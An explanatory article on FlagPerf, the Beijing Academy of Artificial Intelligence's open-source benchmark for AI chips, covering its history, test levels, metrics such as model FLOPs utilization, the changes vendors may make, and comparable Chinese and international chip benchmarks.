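# FlagPerf, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's open benchmark for AI chips

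## What FlagPerf is, where it came from and who takes part

FlagPerf is an open-source platform for benchmarking AI chips. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research laboratory, develops it with makers of AI hardware and software. A user installs the code on a server that holds the chip, then runs a set of AI models and smaller tests. These cover both training (teaching a model from data) and inference (using the finished model). Chips from different makers run the same tests, so the results can help a buyer compare a Chinese chip with a foreign one. US export controls have made this comparison a practical concern for Chinese data centres.

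### Chips, software and peak speed

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built or adapted for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the products. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators, and the Chinese company Huawei sells a line called Ascend.

Chipmakers usually advertise an accelerator by its peak speed, the number of calculations per second it would complete if all its arithmetic units worked without pause. This speed is commonly given in TFLOPS, or trillions of calculations per second, at a given numerical precision. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) lists 345 TFLOPS at 16-bit precision for the P800, a chip from Baidu's affiliate Kunlunxin, up from 128 for the previous generation. TechInsights considers the P800's computing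 power comparable to that of Nvidia's A100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B.

Real models rarely run at a chip's peak speed, partly because the chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. For example, a language model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the chip reads all the parameters and performs about 20 billion calculations. At 345 TFLOPS, the calculations would take about 0.06 milliseconds. If we assume for illustration that the memory delivers 2 terabytes per second, the reading takes 10 milliseconds, more than 170 times as long. A chip with twice the peak speed and the same memory would be barely any faster at this task. When a chip serves many users at once, it can read the parameters once for all of them, which reduces the reading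 time per token.

AutoDL, a company that rents out GPUs, likewise warns in *性能实测*, a page of speed measurements for its customers, that official computing figures alone do not show how GPUs differ. It measured speed on two image-recognition models. ResNet-50's speed depends heavily on memory as well as arithmetic, while the vision transformer's depends mostly on computing power. The ranking of two chips can therefore change with the model.

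Software accounts for much of the remaining gap. Several layers of software, called the software stack, connect a model to a chip. A developer writes the model in a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks it down into operators, basic computations such as matrix multiplication. For each operator, the framework looks up code suited to the chip. A compiler turns this code into instructions the chip can carry out, and a driver passes them to the hardware. Code for one maker's chip usually doesn't run on another's, so every chip needs its own efficient version of every operator.

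Nvidia has spent years building up this code within CUDA, its programming platform, and most AI software is written for CUDA. Lin Yonghua, BAAI's vice-president and chief engineer, told 高 (2026), in the interview *AI·具身会客厅|对话智源研究院副院长林咏华*, that other chip makers would struggle to maintain an open library of some 1,400 operators by themselves. Lin has an interest in the matter because she started FlagOS, an open-source software stack for many kinds of AI chip that offers such a library, but her point about the amount of work is easy to believe. One FlagOS tool uses AI to write operators, and it produced 765 new ones in a quarter, according to 中华网's news item on the latest version of the stack, *智源众智FlagOS 2.2让前沿模型与多元算力协同演进* (2026). Of these, 416 gave accurate results on at least five Chinese chips and reached 80% of the speed of the chips' native operators.

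The same item gives an example of software speeding up a chip that a buyer already owns. FlagOS developers improved the software that runs GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese language model, on the Ascend 910B. Throughput, the work done per second, rose to 2.04 times its earlier level, while the chip's advertised peak did not change. One way to achieve gains of this kind is to fuse several operators into one, so that the chip doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back.

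Buyers also have to consider future models. Companies write off AI hardware over about five years, Lin told 高, while new model versions come out monthly. A chip with a high peak speed will go unused if nobody adapts the next model to it.

These are reasons to test chip and software together. *AIPerf* (2020), which proposes a benchmark for large AI computing systems, notes that fair comparison is hard because hardware and AI tasks vary and training involves randomness. It credits MLPerf, the leading international benchmark suite, with measuring the joint performance of hardware and software, but adds that this makes machines harder to rank. FlagPerf faces the same difficulty, since its stated purpose, in FlagOS documentation, is to evaluate the actual performance of AI hardware under different combinations of model, framework and compiler. A FlagPerf result therefore applies to a particular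 combination of chip, model, framework and compiler, and the same chip can score differently with another framework or a later compiler.

### From FlagOpen to FlagOS

BAAI was set up in November 2018 and had about 100 employees in 2023. Its founding members include AI companies, universities and research institutes. Outside China, it is best known for Wu Dao, a series of large AI models.

On 28 February 2023, during the first boom around ChatGPT, BAAI launched FlagOpen, a family of open-source projects that supply algorithms, data, tools and evaluation software for large models. According to Cheng (2023), in *China to launch large-scale model systems amid ChatGPT boom*, FlagOpen had been part of a broader Ministry of Science and Technology project to develop open-source platforms since 2021. BAAI counted more than 30 research institutes and universities as partners at the launch and wanted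 FlagOpen to become the Linux of large models. BAAI's head, Huang Tiejun, rejected open source controlled by a single company and called for software developed by a whole community.

FlagPerf became FlagOpen's tool for evaluating hardware. Its code probably went up in late 2022 or in 2023, because SourcePulse's *FlagPerf*, an automatically generated summary of the code repository, dates the project's creation to three years before a snapshot from late 2025 or later. In MindSpore's *Ascend AI Works with FlagOpen to Promote Foundation Model Ecosystem Innovation*, an undated announcement on the website of Huawei's AI framework, Huawei reported a completed FlagPerf test of its own hardware. The announcement is probably from the summer of 2023, since it mentions LLaMA-2, which Meta released that July, and plans for "the second half of the year".

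BAAI presented FlagOpen 2.0 at its annual conference in June 2024, which Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024) covered. On 21 October 2025, FlagPerf was still in FlagOpen's account on the code-hosting site GitHub, with 352 stars (user bookmarks). The project later appeared in the FlagOS account with the same 352 stars, so it probably moved there soon after 21 October.

FlagPerf is part of FlagOS, which also includes tools whose results it can measure. FlagGems supplies operators, FlagTree compiles them for different chips, FlagCX carries data between chips, FlagScale manages the training and running of large models, KernelGen writes new operators, and FlagRelease adapts finished models to new hardware. According to PyTorch, FlagGems intercepts the framework's operator calls and runs its own code instead of the CUDA version, so developers can leave their models unchanged.

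BAAI both maintains the benchmark and leads the development of FlagOS, software that can raise or lower a chip's score on it. If a test compared a chipmaker's own software with FlagOS on the same chip, BAAI would be judging its own product.

FlagOS has grown much larger than the benchmark inside it. In a speech reported by 中华网's *30多国高校教师齐聚 智源研究院众智FlagOS全球AI开放计算师资发展计划第二期开班* (2026), Lin said it covers more than 30 types of chip from over 20 makers and has more than 100 contributing institutions. Beijing's science commission (北京市科委) has also proposed funding work by the model developer ModelBest and by China Telecom's AI company to adapt models to FlagOS and Chinese chips, according to its *2026年度“中央引导地方”及“新一代信息通信技术创新”专项众智FlagOS加速计划方向拟立项课题公示清单*.

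### The chip makers and their double role

Huawei's role in FlagPerf is better documented than any other chip maker's. According to MindSpore, BAAI designed FlagPerf with "multiple AI software and hardware vendors", and four "technical vendors", including Huawei's Ascend business, were cooperating on it. Huawei did not name the other three, and it is unclear whether all four made chips. Huawei contributed by testing Ascend hardware on ResNet-50 jointly with BAAI. The partners planned to move on to GLM and LLaMA, two families of language models.

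SourcePulse lists TensorRT, XTCL and IxRT among the inference engines (programs that run finished models efficiently) that FlagPerf works with. These come from Nvidia, Kunlunxin and another Chinese chip maker, Iluvatar CoreX. An engine's presence suggests that someone has prepared tests for that maker's chips, but it does not establish who wrote the code or whether the maker agreed to take part. Nvidia's engine could be there simply because a comparison with foreign chips needs it.

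Lists of chips that work with FlagOS are longer, but they don't show who takes part in FlagPerf. In August 2026, for instance, 钛媒体's *阿里巴巴开源Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B，众智FlagOS社区同步完成多芯片适配* reported that the FlagOS community had got a new Alibaba model running on chips from nine makers: T-Head, Nvidia, Moore Threads, Huawei Ascend, MetaX, Kunlunxin, Hygon, Tsingmicro and Enflame. The community had also checked the model's numerical accuracy on these chips. This is evidence that the software works, but a company can be listed without ever having submitted code or results to FlagPerf.

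A vendor that takes part helps build the test and then has its own product tested. There is a good practical reason to involve vendors. Lin told 高 that leading model teams used to set up a separate team for each chip maker, sometimes with engineers on site, to get one model running on several chips. A laboratory of BAAI's size could hardly do that for every chip alone. If it tried, a poor score might only mean that its engineers did not know the chip well, and the vendor could fairly complain.

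Vendors could shape the test or the published record in their favour. A company that helps choose the models can suggest ones its chips already run well, and it can publicise good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Huawei said in one announcement that it had taken part in the test, that its hardware had performed excellently, and that FlagPerf was fair and objective. This overlap of roles doesn't make the result wrong, but it is a reason for buyers to give it less weight than a result from a tester that doesn't sell chips.

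FlagPerf protects against this in two ways. Its rules limit vendors' changes to hardware execution, and its code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may use and alter it. A sceptical customer can therefore repeat a vendor's test if they can get the chip and the software version the vendor used.

### Coverage and upkeep

FlagPerf's range has widened since 2023. Huawei's announcement listed nearly 20 models, covering image recognition, language, speech and large general-purpose systems (foundation models). The later summary on SourcePulse lists more than 30 models and over 80 training cases. There are probably more cases than models because one model can count several times, once for each framework or chip it runs on. The summary also mentions two newer additions, LLaMA 3 pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) and tests of single operators.

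Outside interest in FlagPerf has grown slowly. GitHub records how many users have starred a project or copied it to work on (forks), and how many problem reports (issues) and proposed code changes (pull requests) are open. FlagOpen's pages from December 2024 and October 2025 allow a comparison with FlagGems, the operator library.

| Project and date | Stars | Forks | Open issues | Open pull requests |
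|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlagPerf, December 2024 | 326 | 104 | 3 | 1 |
| FlagPerf, October 2025 | 352 | 116 | 7 | 2 |
| FlagGems, December 2024 | 367 | 54 | 25 | 19 |
| FlagGems, October 2025 | 701 | 145 | 50 | 59 |

In ten months, FlagPerf gained 8% in stars while FlagGems nearly doubled. Stars measure attention more than use, and a benchmark needs fewer changes than a library that must keep up with every new model. The gap in pull requests is harder to dismiss. FlagGems had many active contributors and 59 pull requests waiting, while FlagPerf had two pull requests waiting.

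The October 2025 page shows an update to FlagPerf on the 15th of that month, so its developers had not abandoned it. A somewhat later SourcePulse snapshot shows that the last code change came two months before the snapshot, with no new issues or pull requests in the preceding 30 days. The FlagOS 2.0 documentation lists FlagPerf without a version number, but gives one for KernelGen and each of the four core libraries.

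FlagOS as a whole developed much faster in 2026. Version 2.2, released on 30 September, increased its public operators from 564 to 1,454, 中华网 reported. It also added FlagPrism, a debugging tool that shows where a program spends its time on chips from five makers, including Nvidia and Huawei. FlagPrism helps engineers speed up code on a particular chip, but a buyer choosing between chips still needs a common test such as FlagPerf. The age of the test models matters to that buyer. LLaMA 3 came out in April 2024, and by the autumn of 2026 FlagOS developers were tuning chips for GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8.

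## How FlagPerf measures a chip

FlagPerf tests a chip at four levels: basic hardware, single operators, model training and model inference. According to SourcePulse, the tests can run on one chip, on one server with several chips, or on several servers.

The lower levels help explain results at the higher ones. The speed of a whole model shows that a chip is slow but not why. *Benchmarking the Performance and Energy Efficiency of AI Accelerators for AI Training* (2019) raises this objection to MLPerf and to DAWNBench, an earlier suite from Stanford. Vendors submitted many results to both, but the suites mostly reported total training performance without explaining it.

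### The four levels

Basic hardware tests check a chip against its maker's specifications. They usually measure how many calculations the chip completes per second at each numerical precision, how fast it reads its memory, and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. To measure arithmetic speed, a tester can have the chip multiply large matrices repeatedly, which brings it close to its peak.

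Operator tests, which FlagPerf's developers added later, measure how long a single computation takes. According to FlagOS's *Performance Benchmarking Overview*, developers time each FlagGems operator on inputs of several sizes, compare each time with that of PyTorch's own version, and average the speedups. This average can be above 1 even when the operator is slower overall. Suppose PyTorch needs 1 millisecond for each of two input sizes, and a new operator is twice as fast on one and half as fast on the other. The average speedup is 1.25, but the two computations together take 2.5 milliseconds instead of 2. A buyer therefore needs the results for the input sizes their own models use.

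Training tests run a whole model through a framework. FlagPerf supports PyTorch, Google's TensorFlow, Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore. When several chips train one model together, they usually each process different examples and then combine their corrections to the parameters after every step, which takes time. If eight chips in one server process 8,000 images per second and sixteen chips in two servers process 14,400, the second server has added 80% to the speed rather than 100%. Testing only one chip would not measure this loss.

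Inference tests run a trained model on a prepared set of inputs. An inference engine such as TensorRT first converts the model for the chip, so the score depends on the engine as well as the chip. Chips don't have to exchange corrections as they do when training a model together, and a model that fits in one chip's memory can run on that chip alone.

Together, the levels can help locate the cause of poor performance. If a chip comes close to its advertised speed in the hardware test but multiplies matrices slowly in PyTorch, its operator code probably needs work. If the operators are fast but training on several servers is still slow, communication or data loading is a more likely cause. A software update may fix either problem, but not slow memory, which is a hardware limit.

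### What the tests record

FlagPerf has four groups of measures. SourcePulse names them without giving formulas, so the explanations here follow common practice.

- **Functional correctness** is whether the chip can run the model and get the right result. In training, a tester can check whether the model reaches the expected accuracy. Two chips rarely produce identical numbers, because they round and add in different orders, so a test has to allow a small difference.
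- **Performance** covers speed, such as throughput or the time a run takes.
- **Resource use** covers what the run consumes, such as memory and processor time. The monitoring tools that FlagPerf requires give some idea of its scope. Sysstat records the load on a server's main processor, memory and disks, and ipmitool reads built-in sensors, which on many servers include power draw.
- **Fit with existing software**, or "ecosystem adaptability", concerns how well the chip works with the frameworks and models that developers already use. It is the hardest of the four to express as a number. A tester could count the lines of code that a vendor had to change, but a short change can take an expert weeks.

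Throughput can be defined in several ways, depending on which parts of a run are timed. In an invented example, a training run processes 1.2 million images in 1,000 seconds, of which the chips spend 100 on accuracy checks and 150 waiting for data. Throughput is 1,200 images per second over the whole run, 1,333 without the accuracy checks, and 1,600 if only computing time counts. The last figure is the best measure of the chip itself, while the first is closer to what a customer pays for. Two vendors' figures are comparable only if both timed the same parts of their runs.

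### A training test from setup to result

The ResNet-50 test that Huawei and BAAI ran on Ascend hardware illustrates the procedure, which is much the same for other models.

1. The tester copies FlagPerf's code to the servers and opens its training directory. Each server needs Python, the chip's driver, a working network connection and the monitoring tools.
2. The tester downloads the data and, where the test requires one, a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a partly or fully trained model. For ResNet-50, the data is normally ImageNet, with about 1.28 million labelled photographs.
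3. Two kinds of configuration file describe the run. One, host.yaml, covers the servers, and another holds the settings for the model.
4. For a run on several servers, the tester sets up SSH trust, which lets one server start programs on the others without a password.
5. The test can run in a Docker container, a package that holds the framework and its supporting software in fixed versions. Docker is optional but recommended. Without it, a different library version on one server could change the speed or stop the run.
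6. The chips train the model while the monitoring tools record the load on the servers. At the end, the tester takes the speed and accuracy from the training output and sets them beside the monitoring records.

The container and configuration files make it easier for someone else to repeat the run. The driver and the chip's firmware normally stay outside the container and can differ between machines, so a usable report of a result has to give their versions too.

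### Which changes a vendor may make

FlagPerf lets vendors change only how the hardware carries out the work. SourcePulse gives batch size and distributed communication as examples. Without limits, a vendor could swap in an easier task, but a ban on all changes would favour the chip the developers first wrote the test for, which is often Nvidia's.

Batch size is the number of examples a chip processes in one step. A chip with more memory can hold a larger batch, which often keeps its arithmetic units busier. Distributed communication is the exchange of data between chips, and each maker has its own links and software for this. Prescribing a single setting for either would needlessly handicap some chips.

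The rule implies that a vendor may not alter the model's structure, replace the training data or accept a lower accuracy, because any of these would change the task. A smaller model, for instance, would run faster on every chip.

Some changes fall in a grey area between these cases. A vendor could fuse several operators into one, or do some of the arithmetic at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision. Both change how the hardware runs the model, but lower precision can also change the model's answers. Lower precision would double the peak speed on many chips, and the published examples do not show whether FlagPerf allows it.

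Other testers specify in more detail what a vendor may change. In *Benchmark Overview*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, sets out its rules for a set of tests that includes MLPerf's training of Llama 3.1 405B. For a baseline result, a vendor may change compiler options, divide the problem differently among processors and, in general, substitute libraries, but may not edit the code. If the code cannot run on a new chip at all, the laboratory permits limited edits. Chinese accelerators often need such an exception because so much AI code is written for CUDA.

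Even a permitted change, such as a larger batch size, can distort a result. Models trained with very large batches tend to need more passes through the data. In a hypothetical case, a vendor trains ResNet-50 at 2,000 images per second and reaches the target accuracy after 40 passes through ImageNet. A larger batch raises the speed to 2,600 images per second, but the model then needs 55 passes. Throughput rises by 30%, yet training takes 7.5 hours instead of 7.1. A fair comparison of training speeds should therefore include the time each chip takes to reach the same accuracy.

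### Model FLOPs utilization

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) measures how much of a chip's theoretical speed a model actually uses. FLOPs are floating-point operations, such as multiplications and additions. The formula is:

MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ peak operations per second

Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two of these, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes about 42 billion operations per token.

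The two chips in the following example are invented.

| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, trillion operations per second | 312 | 200 |
| Measured speed, tokens per second | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Operations used, trillion per second | 84 | 67.2 |
| MFU | 27% | 34% |

Chip B makes better use of its hardware, but chip A trains the model 25% faster. A is the better choice for a buyer who needs the most speed per chip. If B cost 30% less, though, it would process about 14% more tokens for the same money, which could reverse the choice. MFU is most useful to engineers, because a low value means that better software might still make the chip faster. A has the lower MFU, so it has more room for improvement.

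MFU also depends on how the tester counts operations. The figure of six operations per parameter leaves out part of the attention mechanism, in which a model compares each token with others in the text. This work grows with the length of the text. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and an internal width of 4,096, a common formula adds about 6.4 billion operations per token when the texts are 4,096 tokens long. Including them raises Chip A's MFU from 27% to 31% at the same speed. According to SourcePulse, FlagPerf's instructions require the input length in the calculation for models of this type.

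The peak must be chosen with the same care, because a chip has a different one for each numerical precision. MindStudio's *operator_mfu*, the documentation for a Huawei analysis tool, describes a calculation that accounts for the data type. The tool divides the number of operations in each kernel, a small program that runs on the chip, by the kernel's running time and compares the result with the chip's peak. This differs from the MFU of a whole training run, which also counts the time the chip spends waiting between kernels. If kernels averaged 50% but ran for only 60% of the time, the whole run would reach 30%. A vendor that compared its kernel figure with a rival's whole-run figure would make its own chip look much better.

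### How MLPerf's rules differ

MLPerf, which the consortium MLCommons runs, has a more formal procedure. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies run the tests themselves and submit their results and code by a deadline. They then review one another's entries, and MLCommons publishes the whole round at once.

| | FlagPerf | MLPerf |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces results | Vendors, jointly with BAAI in Huawei's published case | Vendors and other companies |
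| Who reviews them | No known outside review; anyone may repeat a test | Other submitters, before publication |
| Where they appear | Huawei announced its result on MindSpore's website | MLCommons' website, in rounds |
| What vendors may change | Hardware execution, such as batch size and communication | In the "closed" division, the implementation but not the model |
| Main training measure | Several groups of measures | Time to reach a set accuracy |

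MLPerf's review is stronger than a vendor's own assurance because rival companies have the knowledge and motive to find tricks in one another's code. Companies that publish an MLPerf score outside this process must label it as unverified. But MLPerf doesn't prevent selective reporting, because a company can enter only the tests that suit its chips or not take part at all.

FlagPerf's code is open, so customers can test a chip without waiting for a benchmarking round. But only customers who have the chip and enough skilled staff can check a result by repeating the test. The rest have to trust whoever ran it, and they have better reason to trust MLPerf's results.

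### Limits of the design

According to SourcePulse's snapshot, FlagPerf did not cover whole clusters, "client-side" performance (probably speed on users' own devices), or work other than offline batches.

In an offline test, all the inputs are ready before the test begins, and only the total speed counts. A chatbot's users arrive at unpredictable times, and each wants a quick answer. Suppose one chip answers 64 questions together in 8 seconds, while another answers 8 in 1.2 seconds. The first does better in the offline test, at 8 questions per second compared with 6.7, but its users wait almost seven times as long. MLPerf's inference suite has both an offline test and a "server" test, in which requests arrive at random and the system must answer within a time limit.

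Tests on several servers can miss the breakdowns and network congestion that start to matter in clusters of thousands of chips. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a group of 16 would have a failure about every 114 days and a group of 10,000 about every four and a half hours. A large training run must therefore save its progress often and recover quickly, and a short test on two servers shows little about how well a system does either.

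These limits probably still hold in late 2026. FlagPerf's code was changing slowly at the time of the snapshot, and other FlagOS tools now cover some of what it lacks. ClawHub's *Perf Test Flagos*, an add-on for AI agents, tests a model while it is serving requests. Four of its five workloads combine short or long inputs with short or long answers, and the fifth sends many requests at once. It records the delay before the first token, the time per token after that, and throughput. Version 2.2 of FlagOS also brought measured improvements for inference on ARM chips in users' devices, according to 中华网. Neither development broadens FlagPerf itself, and a buyer comparing chips for a chatbot would need to run *Perf Test Flagos* separately on each one.

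A fixed benchmark also becomes less useful over time, because developers move to new kinds of model while vendors keep improving their code for the old ones to get scores that attract customers. FlagPerf's maintainers have responded by adding models. The project has access to a developer of current models through one participant, Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM language models. MLPerf also changes its tests. *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS* (Hart, 2026) reports that MLPerf's September 2026 inference round added tests of AI agents and of systems that look up documents before answering.

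When FlagPerf adds a model, vendors must adapt it to every chip, and scores on it cannot be compared with scores on older models. It is also hard to add models as quickly as new designs appear. FlagOS 2.2 includes operators for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and for Mamba, a design that replaces attention with a running summary of the text. Developers wrote eight new fused operators for a single model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. LLaMA 3, one of FlagPerf's newer training tests, uses neither mixture-of-experts layers nor Mamba, so a chip could score well on it without having fast code for either.

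## What FlagPerf and similar tests have found

Published accounts of FlagPerf describe its method in far more detail than its results. To compare a Chinese chip with an Nvidia chip, a buyer would need both chips' throughput and accuracy on the same model, along with the number of chips, numerical precision, batch size and test date. The accounts contain no such pair of results, although the project's code repository may. Several other Chinese organisations run similar tests, and their announcements rarely give scores for individual chips either.

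### Huawei's ResNet-50 test

Huawei and BAAI completed a FlagPerf test of Ascend hardware on the image-recognition model ResNet-50, probably in mid-2023. According to MindSpore, the results "proved that Ascend hardware boasts excellent performance". Huawei did not name the chip, give its speed or compare it with any other chip.

An Ascend chip and its software evidently worked together well enough to finish a standard job, but their speed is unknown. "Excellent" could mean faster than Nvidia's best chip of the time, or only faster than Huawei's previous one.

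ResNet-50 is also an easy test by the standards of large language models. It has about 25 million parameters, which take up roughly 50 megabytes at two bytes each, while the smallest LLaMA-2 model has 7 billion parameters. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because these methods also store gradients and running averages, so training that model takes about 112 gigabytes. An Ascend 910B has 64 gigabytes, so several chips have to share the work and constantly exchange data. A good ResNet-50 result is weak evidence of how well the chips work together in this way.

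Huawei also called Ascend's performance in training Aquila, BAAI's own language model, "industry-leading", both on one server and on several. Again it gave no figure and named no competitor. Both claims are now mainly of historical interest, because Huawei has released newer chips and changed its software.

### Speed gains from FlagOS

BAAI and its partners publish more numbers about FlagOS than about FlagPerf. Most of these compare new software with old on the same chip. For FlagOS 2.2, 中华网 reported an overall operator speedup of about 27%, based on tests of more than a thousand operators on ten kinds of chip. The report did not break the gain down by chip, so a few large improvements could account for much of it.

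The update increased GLM-5.3-Flash's throughput on the Ascend 910B by a factor of 2.04, but a buyer can't tell from this published ratio how the chip compares with a rival. If the 910B had previously run the model at 30% of the rival's speed, it would now reach 61%. If it had started at 60%, it would now be 22% faster than the rival.

FlagOS's developers also used this result to compare costs. Under specified conditions, renting the chips cost 19.4% to 27.6% less than the price of a comparable commercial service. But that price also has to cover the provider's other costs and its profit, so the gap doesn't measure how the 910B compares with another chip. Lin Yonghua of BAAI acknowledged to Gao that the industry doesn't yet have a standard way to calculate such savings.

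### ByteDance's xpu-perf

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, maintains a chip benchmark called ByteMLPerf in a code repository named xpu-perf. ByteDance buys AI chips in large numbers, so it has a motive to find their weaknesses.

ByteDance's *ByteMLPerf Benchmark Tool* has inference, micro and training tests. The inference tests run common models such as ResNet-50 and the older language model BERT, with a separate set for large language models. The micro tests measure single operations, such as matrix multiplication or an exchange of data between chips. The training tests were still under development in early 2026. ByteDance also assesses how usable a chip's compiler is and how much it covers, which matters to a company that has to keep adapting new models. Chip makers follow ByteDance's guides to write the code that connects their chips to the tests.

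The project lists products from five vendors. Two are Chinese (Stream Computing and Moffett AI) and three are foreign (Intel, its subsidiary Habana, and the British company Graphcore). Nvidia is not on the list. The list gives specifications for four of the products. For these four, the general inference performance column links to introductions to the chips instead of showing scores. The language model column is empty for all five vendors.

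Specifications alone can be very misleading. Moffett's S30 has the highest 16-bit peak on the list, at 1,440 TFLOPS, compared with 280 for Graphcore's C600 and 128 for Stream Computing's P920. But Moffett's figure is for models with 32-fold sparsity, in which 31 of every 32 parameters are zero and the chip can skip them. If the S30's speed fell in proportion on a model without such zeros, it would reach 45 TFLOPS, the lowest of the three.

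The specifications are still enough to rule some chips out. The P920 has 16 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 119.4 gigabytes per second. A language model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would just fit, but the chip would need about 117 milliseconds to read it for each token, so a single user would get fewer than nine tokens per second, however good the software was.

### DeepLink's correctness tests

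DeepLink, a project of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, helps developers run PyTorch models on Chinese chips. DeepLink's *多训练芯片通用框架(ditorch)* lists models that its developers have adapted to Nvidia's chips and to eight Chinese ones, two from Huawei and one each from MetaX, T-Head, Iluvatar CoreX, Biren, Cambricon and Hygon. Models from the Llama, InternLM and Qwen families run on nearly all of them. It marks the two largest models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek V3, as still in development.

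DeepLink tests whether a chip calculates correctly. Its suite has more than 11,000 test cases for operators, some of them taken from real training runs of over 40 models. An engineer runs the cases on an Nvidia machine and saves the inputs and outputs as a reference. The engineer then copies them to a machine with another chip, runs the same operators on the same inputs, and compares the outputs. The test does not compare the chips' speed.

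The tools need a limit on how much the answers can differ. In a sample run on Huawei's 910B, with the server's main processor as the reference, a tool accepted a difference of 237.75 in one calculation and rejected one of 1,473.75 in another, presumably because it measured each error relative to the size of the numbers. For DeepLink's PyTorch extension, developers can also set a separate tolerance for each chip and skip tests that are too strict for it, so two chips that both pass may have met different standards.

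DeepLink's tools can also measure speed, and one of its examples shows how easily such a measurement goes wrong. With Huawei's version of PyTorch, the same division took 69.6 milliseconds on the first run, 0.087 on the second and 0.049 on the third. Software often has to prepare code and reserve memory the first time it performs an operation. Timing only the first run would make the chip look about 1,400 times slower than timing only the third.

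### Ten Chinese chips in seven scenarios

Beijing Electronic Digital & Intelligence (北电数智) has run the broadest of these comparisons. The company operates a cluster of about a thousand accelerators from different Chinese makers. It built the cluster for a testing programme that began in January 2024 with support from Beijing's economy and information technology bureau.

千龙网's *北电数智搭建先进计算迭代验证平台，释放国产芯片算力价值* (2026), a promotional article from 1 December, describes 北电数智's latest test. It covered ten Chinese chips in seven kinds of AI service, including document analysis, live conversation and work that combines several tasks. The testers varied the number of simultaneous requests and measured response delay, output speed and stability. These measurements are closer to what a data centre needs to know than the results of an offline test.

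The company concluded that the newest Chinese chips had improved markedly and that each chip had its own strengths. The article does not name the chips, include scores or mention weaknesses. Chip makers took part in the test, and the company may have had to promise them discretion to get their cooperation.

The finding that every chip had strengths is also not very informative, because chance could produce a similar result. If all ten chips were equally good and chance alone decided which came first on each of three measures in each of seven scenarios, about nine of them would still win at least one of the 21 comparisons. A buyer needs to know how large the differences were and whether they lasted when the testers repeated the runs.

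The company did publish two figures for its own software. On new Chinese hardware, the software raised total throughput by more than 30% and cut the delay before the first token by about half. Like FlagOS's figures, these are improvements over an unstated baseline. The company says it wants to build a standard that lets customers compare chips from different makers and verify the results, but this article doesn't contain enough information for them to do either.

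### A live comparison with Nvidia's H200

Iluvatar CoreX compared its new Tiangai 300 chip with Nvidia's H200 at its own media day in late October 2026. 雷峰网 reported in *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？* that the Tiangai 300 matched the H200's performance in the scenarios tested.

This is the most direct comparison with foreign hardware among these tests, and journalists could watch it. But it took place at Iluvatar's own event, and the company had an incentive to pick tasks that suit its chip. The H200 is still a demanding comparison, but it went on sale in 2024 and Nvidia has since released faster chips. The result makes it plausible that a new Chinese chip can match the H200 on some work. Someone other than Iluvatar would have to choose the tasks to establish how much.

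### Tests of software agents

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs a family of benchmarks called AISHPerf. Version 3.0, from June 2026, added two benchmarks for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. One tests agents that find and fix faults in computing clusters, and the other tests agents that write operators. According to 证券时报's *首个智算运维智能体评测基准落地 覆盖5款主流国产芯片*, the operator benchmark examines whether the new code could replace existing operators in a working system.

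Both benchmarks score the agent, so they don't rank chips, but the fault-finding one contains useful information about Chinese hardware. According to 千龙网's *中国信通院发布AI Infra运维领域首个评测基准* (2026), it has 103 test cases, which specialists distilled from nearly 10 billion operating records. The cases involve one foreign chip and five Chinese ones, from Iluvatar, Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Huawei. They include hardware failures, driver problems and faults in communication between chips. The records come from Infinigence, an AI infrastructure company that helped build the benchmark. If the cases for all five Chinese chips come from these records, the chips are in real use, and their operators have had enough problems with them to supply test cases.

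*KernelGenBench*, a similar project from FlagOS, tests how well language models and agents write operators for several kinds of chip, using a set of 210 operators. A poor result could reflect a weak language model, a chip with little public documentation, or both.

CAICT began work on something closer to a chip test in July 2026. 证券时报's *中国信通院正式启动“AISHPerf大模型训练与推理工程实践性能基准研究工作* describes a study of clusters with 1,000 to 10,000 chips. CAICT plans to define measures such as model FLOPs utilization, the share of time a cluster spends on useful training, and how much efficiency it loses as it grows. It also plans to give typical values for each, which would help a buyer judge whether a vendor's figure is normal. CAICT gave no results at the launch, and it intends to draw partly on companies' published technical reports, which are selective.

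### AIPerf's turn to cloud services

AIPerf started in 2020 as a ranking of large AI computers. It originally had each machine search automatically for good neural network designs and counted the operations the machine completed per second. This single number made it easy to rank machines of very different sizes.

The 2026 edition of AIPerf, presented in Beijing on 15 November, ranks companies that sell access to language models. Zhai Jidong, a Tsinghua University professor who presented the rankings, explained the change by saying that the Chinese industry now measures value in tokens more than in raw computing power. 赵 (2026), in *2026人工智能算力国际排行榜AIPerf发布*, describes three rankings, for delay, throughput and range of functions. The testers sent every provider the same prompts for the same model in the same period. They used servers in several regions and measured continuously, so that a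 provider could not rank well because of a single good run.

PPIO ranked first for low delay and Kingsoft Cloud for high throughput. Only Kingsoft and China Mobile's cloud made the top five on both lists, which suggests that providers that do well on one measure don't always do well on the other. The article names the leading providers but doesn't give their scores, and refers readers to the AIPing website for the data.

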